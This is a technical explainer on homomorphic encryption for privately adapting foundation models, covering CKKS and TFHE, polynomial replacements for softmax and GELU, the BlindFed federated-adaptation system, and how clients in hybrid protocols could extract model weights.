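# Adapting proprietary foundation models on private data with homomorphic encryption, and the risk of model extraction

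## Two secrets, and which of them encryption protects

Homomorphic encryption allows encrypted numbers to be added and multiplied without decrypting them. Researchers have proposed using it to adapt foundation models, the large neural networks that companies train on broad data and that they or their customers later fit to particular tasks. Suppose a company has a model that classifies everyday photographs, and a few hospitals want a version for tissue slides. The hospitals have the slides the company lacks, but privacy rules keep them from sharing slides with the company or each other, and the company will not hand out its model. Tastan and Nandakumar (2025), in *A Framework for Double-Blind Federated Adaptation of Foundation Models*, call this pair of demands double-blind privacy, meaning that the data owners should learn nothing about the model and the model owner should learn nothing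 about the data.

The parties are usually called the server and the client. The server owns the model and computes with it. The client owns private data, and there may be several clients.

Both the client and the server have something to lose. Galanopoulos, Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model*, point out that a leaked genome can't be replaced like a password. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, observe that a customer who copies a pay-per-query model can stop paying for it. A copy can also reveal information about the training data, and a fraudster with a copy of a fraud filter can practise evading it.

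*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) surveys two alternatives to homomorphic encryption. Secure multi-party computation lets parties jointly compute a result while each keeps its own input hidden, but it takes about five minutes per word fragment for the language model LLaMA-7B. Trusted hardware, meaning processors that seal a computation off from the machine's operator, adds less than 7% to the running time, but everyone must trust the manufacturer. Homomorphic encryption needs no trusted chip and, in its pure form, no exchange of messages while the computation runs, but it requires an enormous amount of arithmetic.

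### The model and its adaptation

Many foundation models are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks. DNAGPT, the model that Galanopoulos and his co-authors ran on encrypted data, has twelve. It cuts a stretch of DNA into pieces of six letters, called tokens, and represents each token as a vector of 768 numbers. Inside a block, a normalisation step brings each vector to a standard scale. Three linear layers then turn every vector into a query, a key and a value. The attention step scores each token's query against the keys of that token and the ones before it, converts the scores into proportions with a function called softmax, and mixes the values in those proportions. After another linear layer and another normalisation, the block expands each vector to 3,072 numbers, applies a smooth nonlinear function called GELU to each number, and shrinks the result back to 768.

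A linear layer computes y = Wx + b, multiplying the incoming vector x by a weight matrix W and adding a fixed vector b, the bias. Normalisation, softmax and GELU are nonlinear and involve roots, exponentials or divisions. Almost all of what the model has learned is in the linear layers, while the nonlinear functions are public formulas. Activations are the numbers passed from one layer or block to the next.

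Adapting such a model requires knowing which way to change its weights. The standard tool is the gradient, which measures how much a small change in each weight would raise or lower the error. Backpropagation computes gradients by working from the output back through the layers. Full fine-tuning computes them for every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, keeps the original matrices fixed and trains low-rank corrections to some of them, which drastically reduces the number of trained weights. But the corrections sit inside the model, so computing their gradients still requires backpropagating through it.

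Linear probing and parallel adapters avoid backpropagation through the foundation model. Linear probing freezes the model and trains a single linear layer on its final output. A parallel adapter is a small trainable network beside the frozen model that takes the model's activations as input, and its gradients never enter the model. One can also estimate gradients from forward passes alone, but that requires a great many passes. Tastan and Nandakumar regard backpropagation through a foundation model as infeasible in practice when the data stay encrypted, so they chose a parallel adapter for BlindFed, their system for training on private images. This choice affects the other secret, the model, because a client that trains the adapter on its own machine needs the model's activations in readable form.

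### Computing on numbers the server cannot read

Joye (2022), in *SoK*, illustrates one scheme with a toy example. The four possible messages, 0 to 3, sit at positions 0, 16, 32 and 48 on a circle of 64 positions. All arithmetic wraps round at 64, as a clock does at 12.

Suppose the client's secret key is the three bits 1, 0, 1. To encrypt the message 2, the client draws three random numbers, called the mask, say 20, 51 and 30. It adds the first and third, where the key has a 1, to get 50. It then adds the message's position, 32, and a small random error called the noise, say 3. The total is 85, which wraps round at 64 to give 21. The ciphertext is the mask followed by this result, (20, 51, 30, 21). To decrypt it, the client subtracts 50 from 21, which wraps round to 35, and rounds to the nearest of the four message positions. That position is 32, which stands for the message 2.

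The scheme's security depends on the noise. Without it, a few ciphertexts of known messages would give a set of linear equations that anyone could solve for the key. The scheme relies on the assumption that the noisy equations are infeasible to solve when the key is long enough. A typical key in Joye's account has 630 bits.

Suppose the client now encrypts the message 1 with the mask 7, 12, 40 and noise 4, which gives (7, 12, 40, 3). The server, which has no key, can add the two ciphertexts entry by entry to get (27, 63, 6, 24). When the client decrypts this sum, it gets position 55, rounds to 48, and reads 3, which is 2 + 1. The noise terms 3 and 4 have also added up to 7, the largest error that rounding can correct. If the server then adds an encryption of 0 with noise 2, the position moves to 57, which rounds to 64, equivalent to 0, so the client reads 0 instead of 3.

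Multiplying a ciphertext by a known whole number also multiplies its noise, so tripling the first ciphertext above would already make it decrypt incorrectly. Real schemes use circles with billions of positions or more, which leaves correspondingly more room for noise. For a linear layer, the server only needs to multiply by known numbers, since it holds its own weights unencrypted. Attention is harder because queries and keys both come from the encrypted input, so the server must multiply one ciphertext by another, which takes more complex computation and makes the noise grow faster. In both cases, only a limited number of multiplications can follow one another before decryption fails.

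Bootstrapping removes this limit. The client gives the server an encrypted copy of the secret key, and the server uses it to run the decryption procedure under encryption. This produces a new ciphertext of the same message, with the noise reduced to a fixed, low level. The idea comes from Craig Gentry, who built the first fully homomorphic scheme in 2009.

Two schemes matter for neural networks. The toy example is a small version of TFHE, which encrypts bits or short integers and decrypts them exactly as long as the noise stays within bounds. When the server refreshes a ciphertext by bootstrapping, it can also apply any function of one variable from a lookup table, including a nonlinear one.

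CKKS, named after its inventors' initials, works with approximate numbers instead. In *Homomorphic Encryption for Arithmetic of Approximate Numbers*, Cheon, Kim and colleagues treat the noise as one more rounding error in a calculation that already has them. With a scale of 1,000, for instance, the client would store 1.5 as 1,500 and 2.25 as 2,250. Their product, 3,375,000, has a scale of a million, so the server divides by 1,000 and gets 3,375, which stands for 3.375. This rescaling also shrinks the circle by a factor of 1,000, so a ciphertext starts with a fixed number of levels and uses one at each multiplication. According to *Network and Compiler Optimizations for Efficient Linear Algebra Kernels in Private Transformer* (2025), the scale grows even when one of the two factors is an unencrypted weight, so linear layers use up levels too. Bootstrapping in CKKS restores levels but doesn't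 remove the small inaccuracies.

CKKS packs long vectors into one ciphertext (32,768 numbers in the DNAGPT experiment), which makes it attractive for large matrices. It has no lookup table and can only add and multiply, so the server has to replace softmax, GELU and normalisation with polynomials that approximate them over some range of inputs. A closer approximation uses more levels.

*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) puts the overhead of both schemes at two to five orders of magnitude in memory and computation. Joye reports an even larger slowdown for a small twenty-layer network, which took 0.17 milliseconds on plain data and 115 seconds on encrypted data on the same personal computer, nearly 700,000 times as long.

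Bootstrapping has long taken the largest share of computing time. *Practical and Private Hybrid ML Inference with Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Biswas, Chartier and colleagues, 2025) found that it took 63% to 82% of the total time for three image classifiers in Orion, a leading CKKS system. But bootstrapping is getting faster. *TUTTI* (Köstler and Guimarães, 2026) puts the conventional CKKS method at about nine seconds for 32,768 numbers on a single processor core, while its own method refreshes 4,096 numbers in 46 to 83 milliseconds on a machine running 192 threads. The token vectors of one DNAGPT input, 103 tokens of 768 numbers each, would fill about twenty such batches, so refreshing them all once would take roughly one to two seconds. Speed alone is thus a weaker reason to avoid bootstrapping than it was a year ago, but memory can still be an obstacle. When Galanopoulos and his co-authors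 tried to chain DNAGPT's blocks together without the client's help, the keys and other material for the computation exceeded their accelerator's 80 gigabytes of memory, although they note that a different system, THOR, has run a whole transformer that way.

### What the client sees

The client generates the secret key and keeps it, so the server handles only ciphertexts and cannot read the data. Encryption under the client's key cannot hide the model from the client, who can decrypt whatever the server sends. In the standard arrangement, which *Beyond Latency* (2026) describes, the weights are unencrypted on the server and stay hidden from the client only because the server never sends them.

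How much the client can learn therefore depends on what the server returns. Under full encryption, the server runs the entire computation on ciphertexts, and the client decrypts only the final output. The client sees roughly what any customer of an online prediction service sees, plus any traces the computation leaves in the noise of the returned ciphertext.

In hybrid inference, the client decrypts intermediate activations, re-encrypts them and sends them back to the server. Each new ciphertext starts with low noise and all its levels available, so the server never needs to bootstrap. In the most common version, the client also computes the nonlinear steps exactly, on unencrypted numbers, while the server computes the linear layers. Galanopoulos and his co-authors divided DNAGPT this way, with the client computing both normalisations, the softmax and the GELU in each block. Their system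 used less than 10 gigabytes of accelerator memory and gave the right label, but one input of 600 DNA letters took 6,683 seconds, nearly two hours, excluding network time. In BlindFed, the client decrypts less often, after each whole block. Safhire, the system of Biswas and colleagues, lets the client decrypt after every linear layer but shuffles the numbers first.

| | Full encryption | Hybrid inference |
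|---|---|---|
| What the client decrypts | The final output | Activations throughout, and the final output |
| Who computes the nonlinear functions | The server, on ciphertexts | Usually the client, on plain numbers |
| Bootstrapping | Needed for deep networks | Not needed |
| Exchanges between client and server | One | One for each stretch of layers |

A claim that a model is safe must also specify how the client might behave. A semi-honest client follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from everything it sees. Tastan and Nandakumar assume that both the hospitals and the server are semi-honest. A malicious client may send any values, including crafted inputs and altered activations. Biswas and colleagues allow for clients that send arbitrary inputs in every round, but assume a semi-honest server.

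The server has no direct way to check the semi-honest assumption, though the assumption may look reasonable for a contract between a hospital and a software company. In hybrid inference, the client (here, the hospital) is supposed to decrypt some activations, apply GELU, and return the result encrypted. If it returns something else, the server cannot tell from the ciphertext, because the encryption that protects the hospital's data also hides the substitution.

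### What counts as a stolen model

Model extraction means rebuilding a model's weights, or a working copy of its behaviour, from what a client can observe. The strictest version is recovering the exact weights. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) show in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* that inputs and outputs alone can never achieve this for many common networks, because different weights can produce identical behaviour. For example, swapping two rows of a hidden layer's weight matrix and the matching entries of its bias, which swaps two neurons, leaves the output unchanged if the corresponding columns of the next layer's matrix are swapped too. In networks that use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights also leaves the output unchanged.

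So attackers usually try to recover the weights up to a harmless reordering, which is just as useful to a thief. The reordering is harmless only if the two adjoining layers agree on the order. Someone who has the rows of each layer in an unrelated random order has all the numbers but not yet a working model. Some researchers use a weaker standard. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) counts an attack as structural extraction if it recovers only the directions of the rows in a layer's first matrix, in any order and with either sign.

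A functional copy gives nearly the same answers as the original but need not share any of its weights. *Navigating the Deep* (2025) defines such a copy as one whose output lies within a relative error ε of the original's with probability at least 1 − δ. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, the two would agree to within 1% on at least 99.9% of inputs. An attacker can obtain an approximate copy by knowledge distillation, which trains one network (the student) to reproduce the outputs or activations of another (the teacher). Jagielski and colleagues distinguish fidelity, which is agreement with the original even where the original is wrong, from accuracy, which is doing the task well. Most commercial thieves would presumably be satisfied with high accuracy.

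### Reading a layer off its answers

Hybrid inference without further protection exposes the model in the strictest sense. Suppose the server holds a linear layer y = Wx + b with two inputs and two outputs, where the rows of W are (3, 2) and (1, 5), and b is (1, −2). The client knows none of these numbers. It encrypts three vectors it chooses and decrypts the results the server returns.

| Vector x that the client sends | Vector y that it decrypts | What it works out |
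|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, −2) | b = (1, −2) |
| (1, 0) | (4, −1) | First column of W: (4, −1) − (1, −2) = (3, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (3, 3) | Second column of W: (3, 3) − (1, −2) = (2, 5) |

Three queries have revealed all six numbers. In general, querying the zero vector returns b, and querying a vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere returns b plus the i-th column of W, so the client can recover a layer with d inputs in d + 1 queries. Biswas and colleagues describe this attack to show why a hybrid protocol needs some protection beyond encryption. For a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, the size of the query, key and value layers in DNAGPT, the client needs 769 queries to obtain 590,592 numbers. These may take fewer than 769 runs, because a transformer applies the same linear layer to every token. A client that could set all 103 token vectors freely would need only eight runs.

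Crafted vectors make the subtraction easy, but any d + 1 inputs will do if none lies in the flat space that the others span. A semi-honest client that computes the nonlinear steps knows each linear layer's input and decrypts its output, so ordinary patient data also provide equations. If those data vary in fewer than d directions, W remains undetermined in the missing directions, although a copy that is wrong only there would still work on similar data. Small errors from CKKS or rounding make the answer slightly inexact, and more queries help average them out.

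Tramèr and colleagues applied this principle without encryption in 2016 to logistic regression, a model that computes a weighted sum of d inputs plus a constant and converts it into a probability. Anyone who sees the probability can undo the conversion, so d + 1 random queries are enough to solve for the d + 1 unknowns. They trained a model of handwritten digits on Amazon's prediction service as a stand-in for a victim's, then recovered it with 650 queries in 70 seconds. Zhao (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, reports that such equation-solving typically takes one to four queries per parameter. A client that decrypts a hidden layer needs far fewer, since each query returns one equation for every output of the layer, which is 768 equations in the DNAGPT example.

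A deep network that reveals only its final output is harder to extract, because the simple equations no longer hold once there are nonlinear steps between the layers. Jagielski and colleagues constructed two-layer networks that return zero almost everywhere, so an attacker has to find by chance the tiny region where they do not. With 256 possible values per input, extracting such a network 30 neurons wide can require on the order of 256 to the tenth power queries, about 10 to the 24th. These networks are worst cases built for the proof. The same researchers recovered the weights of more ordinary two-layer networks from outputs alone, though depth still gives the model owner some protection.

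Hybrid inference removes that protection because it cuts the network at its nonlinear steps and shows the client the values on both sides of each cut. Galanopoulos and his co-authors acknowledge that their own protocol has this weakness. They explain that the observed activations split the network into shallow segments, which a client can fit one at a time with regression that takes little computation. They think keeping the weights on the server may deter casual copying but will not stop a determined client, and they do not claim that the model stays secret.

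## BlindFed: turning a vision transformer into blocks that run under encryption

BlindFed, which Tastan and Nandakumar presented at the computer-vision conference ICCV in 2025, is meant to give double-blind privacy when several clients jointly adapt a server's image model, and also to keep the clients from seeing each other's images. Tastan and Nandakumar tested it on ViT-Base, a vision transformer with about 86 million weights, already trained to classify photographs from ImageNet. The model represents each picture as 577 vectors of 768 numbers and passes them through twelve blocks, built much like those of DNAGPT. Before any client joins, the server has to rebuild these blocks so that they use only additions and multiplications.

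BlindFed makes five assumptions. The server has an auxiliary dataset to train on, which can be public and for a different task. The foundation model is a chain of separate blocks. The clients are "thin", meaning they can encrypt and decrypt but cannot store the model or run it, even in encrypted form. The server has the computing power to run the blocks on ciphertexts. Finally, the server and all the clients are semi-honest.

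The client re-encrypts the activations after each block, so the server's approximations only have to fit within the levels available for one block. The semi-honest assumption matters most for keeping the model secret, but Tastan and Nandakumar do not rely on it entirely. They warn that a malicious client could pair each block's inputs with its outputs and work out the weights. They add safeguards against this, but leave a careful analysis of malicious clients to later work.

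### Replacing the functions that CKKS cannot compute

Softmax raises the number e to the power of each attention score and divides each result by the sum of them all. For the exponential, BlindFed uses the start of its Taylor series, a polynomial of degree 6:

e^x ≈ 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 + x⁴/24 + x⁵/120 + x⁶/720

GELU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost nothing. BlindFed replaces it with a quadratic:

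GELU(x) ≈ 0.125x² + 0.25x + 0.5

A few values show how well the two replacements work.

| x | GELU(x) | Quadratic | e^x | Degree-6 polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.00 | 2.38 | 0.007 | 9.37 |
| −2 | −0.05 | 0.50 | 0.135 | 0.156 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.95 | 1.50 | 7.39 | 7.36 |
| 5 | 5.00 | 4.88 | 148.4 | 113.1 |

The polynomial for e^x is very accurate near zero but very inaccurate at −5. Suppose a token's attention scores for two other tokens are 0 and −5. True softmax gives the first token 99.3% of the attention and the second 0.7%. The polynomial turns the scores into 1 and 9.37, so the first token gets only 9.6% and the second gets 90.4%.

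True softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so 2.5 and −2.5 should give the same proportions as 0 and −5. For 2.5 and −2.5, the polynomial version is nearly right, at 98.6% and 1.4%, because neither score is as far from zero as −5. The same polynomial can therefore be adequate or badly wrong, depending on how far the model's scores are from zero.

The quadratic is a poor match for GELU almost everywhere. Its graph is a U with a minimum of 0.375 at x = −1, so it never comes near zero. GELU maps an input of −10 to almost zero, but the quadratic maps it to 10.5. The constant 0.5 does no harm because it is the same for every input, so the next linear layer can cancel it exactly with a different bias, but changing the bias can't correct the quadratic's rise as inputs fall below −1.

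Softmax and layer normalisation also need division, for which BlindFed uses a method named after Robert Goldschmidt. It computes 1/x as a product:

1/x ≈ (1 + (1 − x)) · (1 + (1 − x)²) · (1 + (1 − x)⁴) · (1 + (1 − x)⁸) · …

Each factor squares the previous power of 1 − x, so the powers shrink very fast if x is between 0 and 2. For x = 0.5, the running product is 1.5, then 1.875, 1.992 and 1.99997, and the correct answer is 2. The powers grow if x is outside that interval. For x = 2.5, four factors give about −262, but the correct answer is 0.4.

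To keep x in the interval, the server uses unencrypted data to find the largest possible x, then scales down the encrypted values by that maximum. But this makes small values even smaller, and the method converges slowly when x is near zero. With the eight factors BlindFed uses, the approximation of 1/x is 92 instead of 100 for x = 0.01, and 226 instead of 1,000 for x = 0.001. The approximation therefore works best when the sums that softmax divides by do not vary too much between inputs.

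If a number inside a block leaves its range, neither the server nor the client can detect it as it happens, because the server sees only ciphertexts and the client decrypts nothing until the block is finished.

### Retraining the rebuilt model

The original weights do not suit the new functions, and errors carry over from each block to the next. The server therefore retrains the rebuilt model by knowledge distillation. It first fine-tunes the original model on the auxiliary dataset to serve as the teacher. The rebuilt model is the student, and its architecture matches the teacher's except for the replaced functions.

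For the first 15 epochs, or passes over the dataset, the student learns to match the teacher's internal values. Each block computes attention in several parallel units called heads, each of which produces a matrix of scores, A = QKᵀ/√d, where Q and K hold the queries and keys and d is the length of one query. The training error combines the squared difference between the student's and the teacher's score matrices, averaged over the heads, with the squared difference between their hidden states, the activations that the blocks produce. The scores are taken before softmax is applied, so the student, which no longer has a softmax, does not have to reproduce its output.

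For another 15 epochs, the student learns to match the teacher's logits, the raw class scores that a classifier converts into probabilities. The server divides both networks' logits by a "temperature" of 5 before comparing them. Suppose the teacher gives a picture a logit of 5 for "cat" and 0 for "dog". Without the division, these become probabilities of 99.3% and 0.7%, and the student learns little more than the winning class. With it, they become 73% and 27%, so the student also learns how close the runner-up was. Training minimizes the cross-entropy between the two sets of probabilities, which is lowest when they agree.

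Retraining can correct much of the approximation error. The student can adjust its biases to cancel the quadratic's constant, or change its weights so that fewer values fall where an approximation is inaccurate. But the two parts of the first training error can conflict. Matching the teacher's scores keeps the student's scores in the range that suited the true exponential, while matching the hidden states may require different scores, because the student's softmax gives different outputs for the same scores.

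Clients take no part in any of this. Tastan and Nandakumar tried two auxiliary datasets. The first, Tiny-ImageNet, has 200 classes of everyday pictures, with 500 training images in each. The second was one medical centre's share of Fed-ISIC2019, a collection of 23,247 skin images in eight diagnostic classes. When the clients' task involved skin images, using everyday pictures instead of skin images as auxiliary data lowered BlindFed's final accuracy by two or three points at most, which helps a company that has no medical data of its own.

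After the rebuilding, the activations that clients decrypt come from the student, so an attack on them would yield the student's weights rather than the original's. This probably gives the owner little protection, because the student was trained for 15 epochs to reproduce the original's activations and would be a good functional copy.

### What the approximations cost in accuracy

Tastan and Nandakumar chose the degree of the softmax polynomial by distilling the model for one epoch with each candidate degree, using unencrypted skin images from one centre.

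| Degree of softmax polynomial | Accuracy after one epoch | Error in attention scores | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75.2% | 44.4 | 16.8 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 38.3 | 19.7 |
| 6 | 84.4% | 33.9 | 22.5 |
| 8 | 84.5% | 30.9 | 25.4 |
| 16 | 85.1% | 20.3 | 36.8 |
| True softmax | 86.9% | 13.6 | 15.4 |

Most of the accuracy gain comes between degrees 2 and 4. Degree 16 beats degree 6 by less than a point and needs about 60% more memory, so BlindFed uses degree 6, which is 2.5 points less accurate than true softmax. These figures come from training runs shorter than the full thirty epochs, so they are better for ranking the candidates than for predicting the finished model's accuracy.

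A similar test of the division method gave 57.9% at setting 2, 76.6% at 4 and 83.0% at 7, the setting BlindFed uses. Exact division gave 83.2%. Setting 10 computes the inverse more accurately than 7 but did worse, at 80.6%. Differences of a point or two in these one-epoch runs are therefore probably noise, including the 0.2-point gap between setting 7 and exact division.

Tastan and Nandakumar also call the setting for division a degree, but it counts squarings. Seven squarings give eight factors, whose product is a polynomial of degree 255. A polynomial of degree n needs about log₂(n + 1) multiplications in a row, so under encryption the division uses about eight levels, while the exponential uses three. With all the approximations, one block takes about 136 seconds per image.

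They report no such test for the quadratic, although it is the crudest of the three replacements. The whole system's accuracy suggests that retraining makes up for much of the damage, but it does not show how much accuracy a better approximation of GELU would add.

### From small models to large ones

BlindFed's two-stage distillation follows TinyBERT, a 2019 method for shrinking language models, and others had already used distillation to speed up private computation. *MPCFormer* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2022) combined distillation with secure multi-party computation, in which softmax and GELU are also slow to compute. Its version of the language model BERT-base kept 97% of the original's performance on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, and ran 2.2 times as fast. On film reviews it performed about as well as the original and ran 5.3 times as fast. THE-X, also from 2022, used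 substitute functions and retraining to run transformers under homomorphic encryption.

These models were small by current standards, and retraining gets more expensive as models grow. Researchers have since run much larger ones. In *SoK: Private LLM Inference using Approximate Homomorphic Encryption*, Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues (2026) count 20 systems that run language models of up to 8 billion parameters entirely under CKKS. Only a fifth of the systems they surveyed keep the whole prompt encrypted and use standard models without retraining or substitutions. But they find that careful approximations preserve accuracy in unmodified models as large as Llama-3-8B. Speed is now the main obstacle, because encrypted inference is about 10,000 times slower than ordinary inference.

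Better control of the range of inputs largely made this possible. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that, for a fixed error, the degree a polynomial needs can grow in proportion to the width of the interval it must cover. That interval is hard to keep narrow in large language models because a few of their activations are enormous. In *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) measured inputs of up to 2,244 to the normalisation step of Llama-2-7B.

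Park and colleagues shrink these outliers in two ways, neither of which needs retraining. Some of the largest values arise when the model first processes certain special tokens. The server therefore puts such tokens before every prompt and computes their effects once, without encryption, since they reveal nothing about the user. This reduced the largest normalisation input from 2,244 to 7.65.

Other outliers always occur in the same few coordinates. The server spreads these outliers out by rotating the activation vectors, and it adjusts the neighbouring weight matrices so that the model's output stays the same. In a vector of 4,096 numbers, a suitable rotation turns a single spike of 64 into 4,096 entries of size 1.

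Softmax can also work with a narrow range, using a method that Fan and colleagues adopt from earlier work. They halve the scores several times, apply the exponential polynomial, and convert the results to proportions. Then they square the proportions and rescale them to add up to 1, once for each halving. For the scores 0 and −5, two halvings give 0 and −1.25. BlindFed's degree-6 polynomial turns these into proportions of 77.7% and 22.3%. One round of squaring and rescaling gives 92.4% and 7.6%, and a second gives 99.3% and 0.7%, which is correct. Most layers of Llama-3-8B need only two rounds, but the last needs five. Each round uses additional levels because rescaling requires an approximate division.

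*MOAI* (2026) computes the exponential as (1 + x/2^r)^(2^r) instead of using a Taylor series, which takes r squarings. With r = 6, this gives 0.0055 at x = −5, close to the true value of 0.0067.

Li, Wu and Miao (2026), in *SPA*, use the exact identity GELU(x) − GELU(−x) = x. GELU is therefore x/2 plus a function that has the same value at x and −x, so they only need to approximate that function, which they do with a polynomial in x². BlindFed's quadratic does not satisfy this identity because its linear term is x/4 instead of x/2. Between −5 and 5, the largest error of Li, Wu and Miao's middle setting is about 0.000007, while the quadratic is off by more than 2 at x = −5.

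They also replaced GELU in Google's Gemma-4-E2B and SiLU, a closely related function, in Llama-3.2-3B, without changing any weights. Accuracy on four multiple-choice tests changed from 55.48% to 55.44% for Gemma and from 63.31% to 63.41% for Llama. These tests ran on unencrypted data and covered only the replacement of the activation function.

Fan and colleagues replaced all the nonlinear functions in Llama-3-8B with polynomials. They measured the range of each function's inputs on sample text, widened it by a factor of 1.2 for safety, and fitted a polynomial to each range. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose only from 12.67 to 12.79 in a test that ran the polynomials on 1,016 tokens of unencrypted data. They don't report perplexity for the encrypted model, but in a separate check it predicted the expected next token three times out of three. A prompt of 128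 tokens took 366 seconds on one H100 graphics processor.

Tuning such settings by hand for every layer is laborious, so *ATLAS* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2026) automates the search. Other researchers still prefer to change the model. *PowerSoftmax*, for example, trains language models with a form of attention that polynomials can approximate more easily. According to *CGF-Softmax* (2026), most evidence for replacing softmax comes from small models such as BERT and from tasks with few possible answers.

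BlindFed therefore needs retraining partly because it uses polynomials that take very little computation. A server could probably substitute more accurate ones and rely less on distillation, but they would use more of each block's levels. The quadratic needs one multiplication between ciphertexts, while Li, Wu and Miao's middle setting needs seven for inputs between −5 and 5, and twelve for inputs between −20 and 20. Their error guarantees, like the safety margins of Fan and colleagues, depend on inputs staying within the chosen range.

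## BlindFed: training on private images, block by block

Once the server has rebuilt its model, each client can train a parallel adapter and a classifier on its own data. Suppose the clients are five hospitals with skin images. Each hospital has its own secret key, so it cannot decrypt another hospital's data.

### One batch, from encryption to averaging

At the start, each hospital encrypts its training images and their labels and uploads them once. The server turns every encrypted image into the 577 vectors that the first block takes as input. This step is linear, so it needs no approximation. Training then proceeds in rounds. In each round, the server picks a random batch of a hospital's images, usually 16, and the two work through it together:

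1. The server runs the first block on the encrypted batch and sends the encrypted results to the hospital.
2. The hospital decrypts them, keeps a readable copy, encrypts them again and sends them back.
3. The server runs the second block on the new ciphertexts, and the exchange repeats up to the twelfth block.
4. The hospital feeds the readable activations into its adapter and classifier, then encrypts the predictions and sends them to the server.
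5. The server compares the predictions with the encrypted labels, computes the batch's average error under encryption, and returns that one number.
6. The hospital decrypts the average error and updates its adapter and classifier.
7. The server averages the updates of all the hospitals through a protocol that hides the individual updates, and every hospital continues from the average.

To make the model harder to copy, the server can also shuffle each batch and withhold the outputs of some blocks.

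The server computes the error, even though the hospital has the labels, because the server chooses and shuffles the batch and the hospital is not supposed to know which label belongs to which prediction. This leaves a gap in the description of step 6, because an average error is not enough to compute a gradient. Suppose the classifier gives each of two images a 70% chance of showing a melanoma, and only one of them does. The average cross-entropy is 0.78 whichever image shows the melanoma, but training should raise the prediction for that image and lower the other.

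For this step, Tastan and Nandakumar refer to the procedure in *Split Learning for collaborative deep learning in healthcare* (Poirot, Vepakomma and colleagues, 2019), but there each hospital computes the gradients from its own labels. The server could instead subtract each label from its prediction, a single operation, and return the encrypted difference. The hospital would then learn the label of each shuffled image, which would partly undo the shuffling.

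The updates need protection too, because they can reveal information about the training images. BlindFed averages them, weighted by the size of each hospital's training set, using secure aggregation, a form of secure multi-party computation. In a typical version, each pair of hospitals agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. If their updates are 2 and 5 and the random number is 40, they send 42 and −35. The server cannot work out either update, but the sum is still 7. The average still carries some information about the data. With only two hospitals, for example, either could subtract its own contribution and recover the other's update.

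After training, every hospital has the same adapter and classifier, but the foundation model stays on the server. To classify a new image, a hospital has to send it through the same encrypted blocks, so it keeps seeing activations for as long as it uses the service.

### Why the client decrypts between blocks

By the counts given earlier, one BlindFed block needs about 28 CKKS levels for its nonlinear functions alone: three for the exponential, eight for each of three divisions (one in softmax and one in each normalisation), and one for the quadratic. The matrix multiplications need additional levels. Twelve blocks in a row would therefore require repeated bootstrapping, which Tastan and Nandakumar consider impractical.

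Instead, the hospital decrypts and re-encrypts the activations to restore the levels, which takes 1.23 seconds per image for each block. As with bootstrapping, the small inaccuracies of CKKS remain.

With the faster bootstrapping of Köstler and Guimarães, a server could refresh one image's 443,136 activation values in about five to nine seconds. A block might need more than one refresh, but the extra time looks acceptable next to the 136 seconds the block itself takes.

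Faster bootstrapping would not remove the need for decryption, because the adapter needs readable activations. Other hybrid systems can keep the activations hidden. *EncFormer* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) lets the client decrypt only values hidden under random masks, and the two parties then compute the nonlinear functions jointly without either seeing the activations. But an adapter on the client's machine could not learn from masked values.

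### The adapter and why LoRA is ruled out

Mercea, Gritsenko and colleagues (2024), in *Time-, Memory- and Parameter-Efficient Visual Adaptation*, use the chain rule to show why LoRA requires backpropagation through the foundation model. Let x₃ be the output of the third block, θ₃ a trained correction inside that block, and E the error. The gradient is then

∂E/∂θ₃ = ∂E/∂x₁₂ · ∂x₁₂/∂x₁₁ · … · ∂x₄/∂x₃ · ∂x₃/∂θ₃

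Each factor from ∂x₁₂/∂x₁₁ to ∂x₄/∂x₃ measures how a small change in one block's output affects the next block's output. Computing it requires the later block's weights, which the hospital does not have, and the activations inside that block, which the server has only in encrypted form. The server would therefore have to run the whole backward pass on ciphertexts. Other systems fine-tune without intermediate decryption, but BlindFed avoids the backward pass through the foundation model.

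Mercea and colleagues designed their parallel adapter to save time and memory, not to protect privacy. They observe that most of the work in a backward pass goes into the factors between blocks, which LoRA still needs even though it trains few weights. BlindFed adopts their adapter. If b₁ to b₁₂ are the outputs of the twelve blocks, the adapter computes

h₀ = b₁₂

h_ℓ = g_ℓ(b_ℓ + h_{ℓ−1}) + h_{ℓ−1}, for ℓ = 1, …, 12

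g_ℓ(z) = α_ℓ W_ℓᵘ GELU(W_ℓᵈ z)

The adapter starts with the foundation model's final output, b₁₂. It then works through the blocks' outputs in order, beginning with the first, and adds a small correction at each step. The classifier uses the result, h₁₂. If all the corrections are zero, h₁₂ equals b₁₂, so the adapter can begin with the foundation model's output and improve on it.

In each correction, the matrix W_ℓᵈ reduces a vector of 768 numbers to r numbers, and W_ℓᵘ expands it back to 768. The trained number α_ℓ scales the result. With r = 16, the two matrices have 24,576 weights in total, compared with 589,824 for a full 768 by 768 matrix. The hospital computes the GELU on unencrypted numbers, so it uses the exact function.

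The gradients pass back from h₁₂ to h₁ through the adapter's own matrices, so the hospital has everything it needs to compute them except the error for each image.

### How accurate the adapted model is

Tastan and Nandakumar tested BlindFed on four image datasets. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each contain 60,000 small colour pictures, in 10 and 100 classes. SVHN has photographs of house numbers, with 73,257 digits for training and 26,032 for testing. Fed-ISIC2019 has skin images from five medical centres.

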